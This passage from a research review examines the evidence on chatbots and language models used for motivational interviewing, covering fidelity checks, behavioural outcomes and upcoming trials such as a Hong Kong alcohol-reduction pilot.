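*New Doc on the Block* covers research up to February 2025, so it misses MIBot and the 2026 trials, but the gaps it identified in MI research mostly remain. Of the six studies it counts as checking fidelity, three had experts judge individual reflections or other pieces of generated text, and two relied on users' impressions or a comparison with another chatbot. Only Steenstra and colleagues' study involved whole sessions by a language model, and experts played the clients. All three randomised trials in the review tested scripted chatbots.

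The review says five studies reported behaviour, but its table of outcomes marks only three. The first is the 2022 smoking trial, where the "behaviour" was an intention to quit. The second tested a GPT-3.5 chatbot for exercise and diet with 11 participants. The review says it led to more requests for help to stop smoking, which looks like a mistake. The third followed 101 people with substance-use problems who used a scripted version of Woebot. Their cravings and substance use fell, but there was no control group. None of the 15 studies measured behaviour over the long term.

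No published study appears to have both had trained coders score a general-purpose model's motivational interviewing (MI) sessions with real clients and checked months later whether those clients had changed. Without both measurements on the same people, researchers cannot tell whether clients do better when a model follows MI more closely.

Two studies may soon fill part of this gap. Ali and colleagues plan a randomised trial comparing a single MIBot session with a simpler digital programme. A pilot at Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong, registered as NCT07450144, will measure drinking itself. According to the copy of its registry entry on Syfrah (2026), it began in March 2026 and aims to recruit 50 patients whose liver disease is linked to both alcohol and metabolic problems such as obesity or diabetes. All receive brief counselling and a booklet. Over three months, half then have four sessions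 with a chatbot and can also contact it at any time, while the other half have four telephone sessions with a trained counsellor.

The researchers will record weekly drinking after three and six months, and the assessors will not know who had the chatbot. A human counsellor is a much harder comparison than a waiting list. But with about 25 people in each group, the trial can show whether a larger one is practical, but probably not which counsellor works better. The entry does not mention MI either. The chatbot gives personalised information and advice, and patients can join only if they already intend to drink less, whereas MI is meant for people who have not made up their minds. The main results are due after May 2027.
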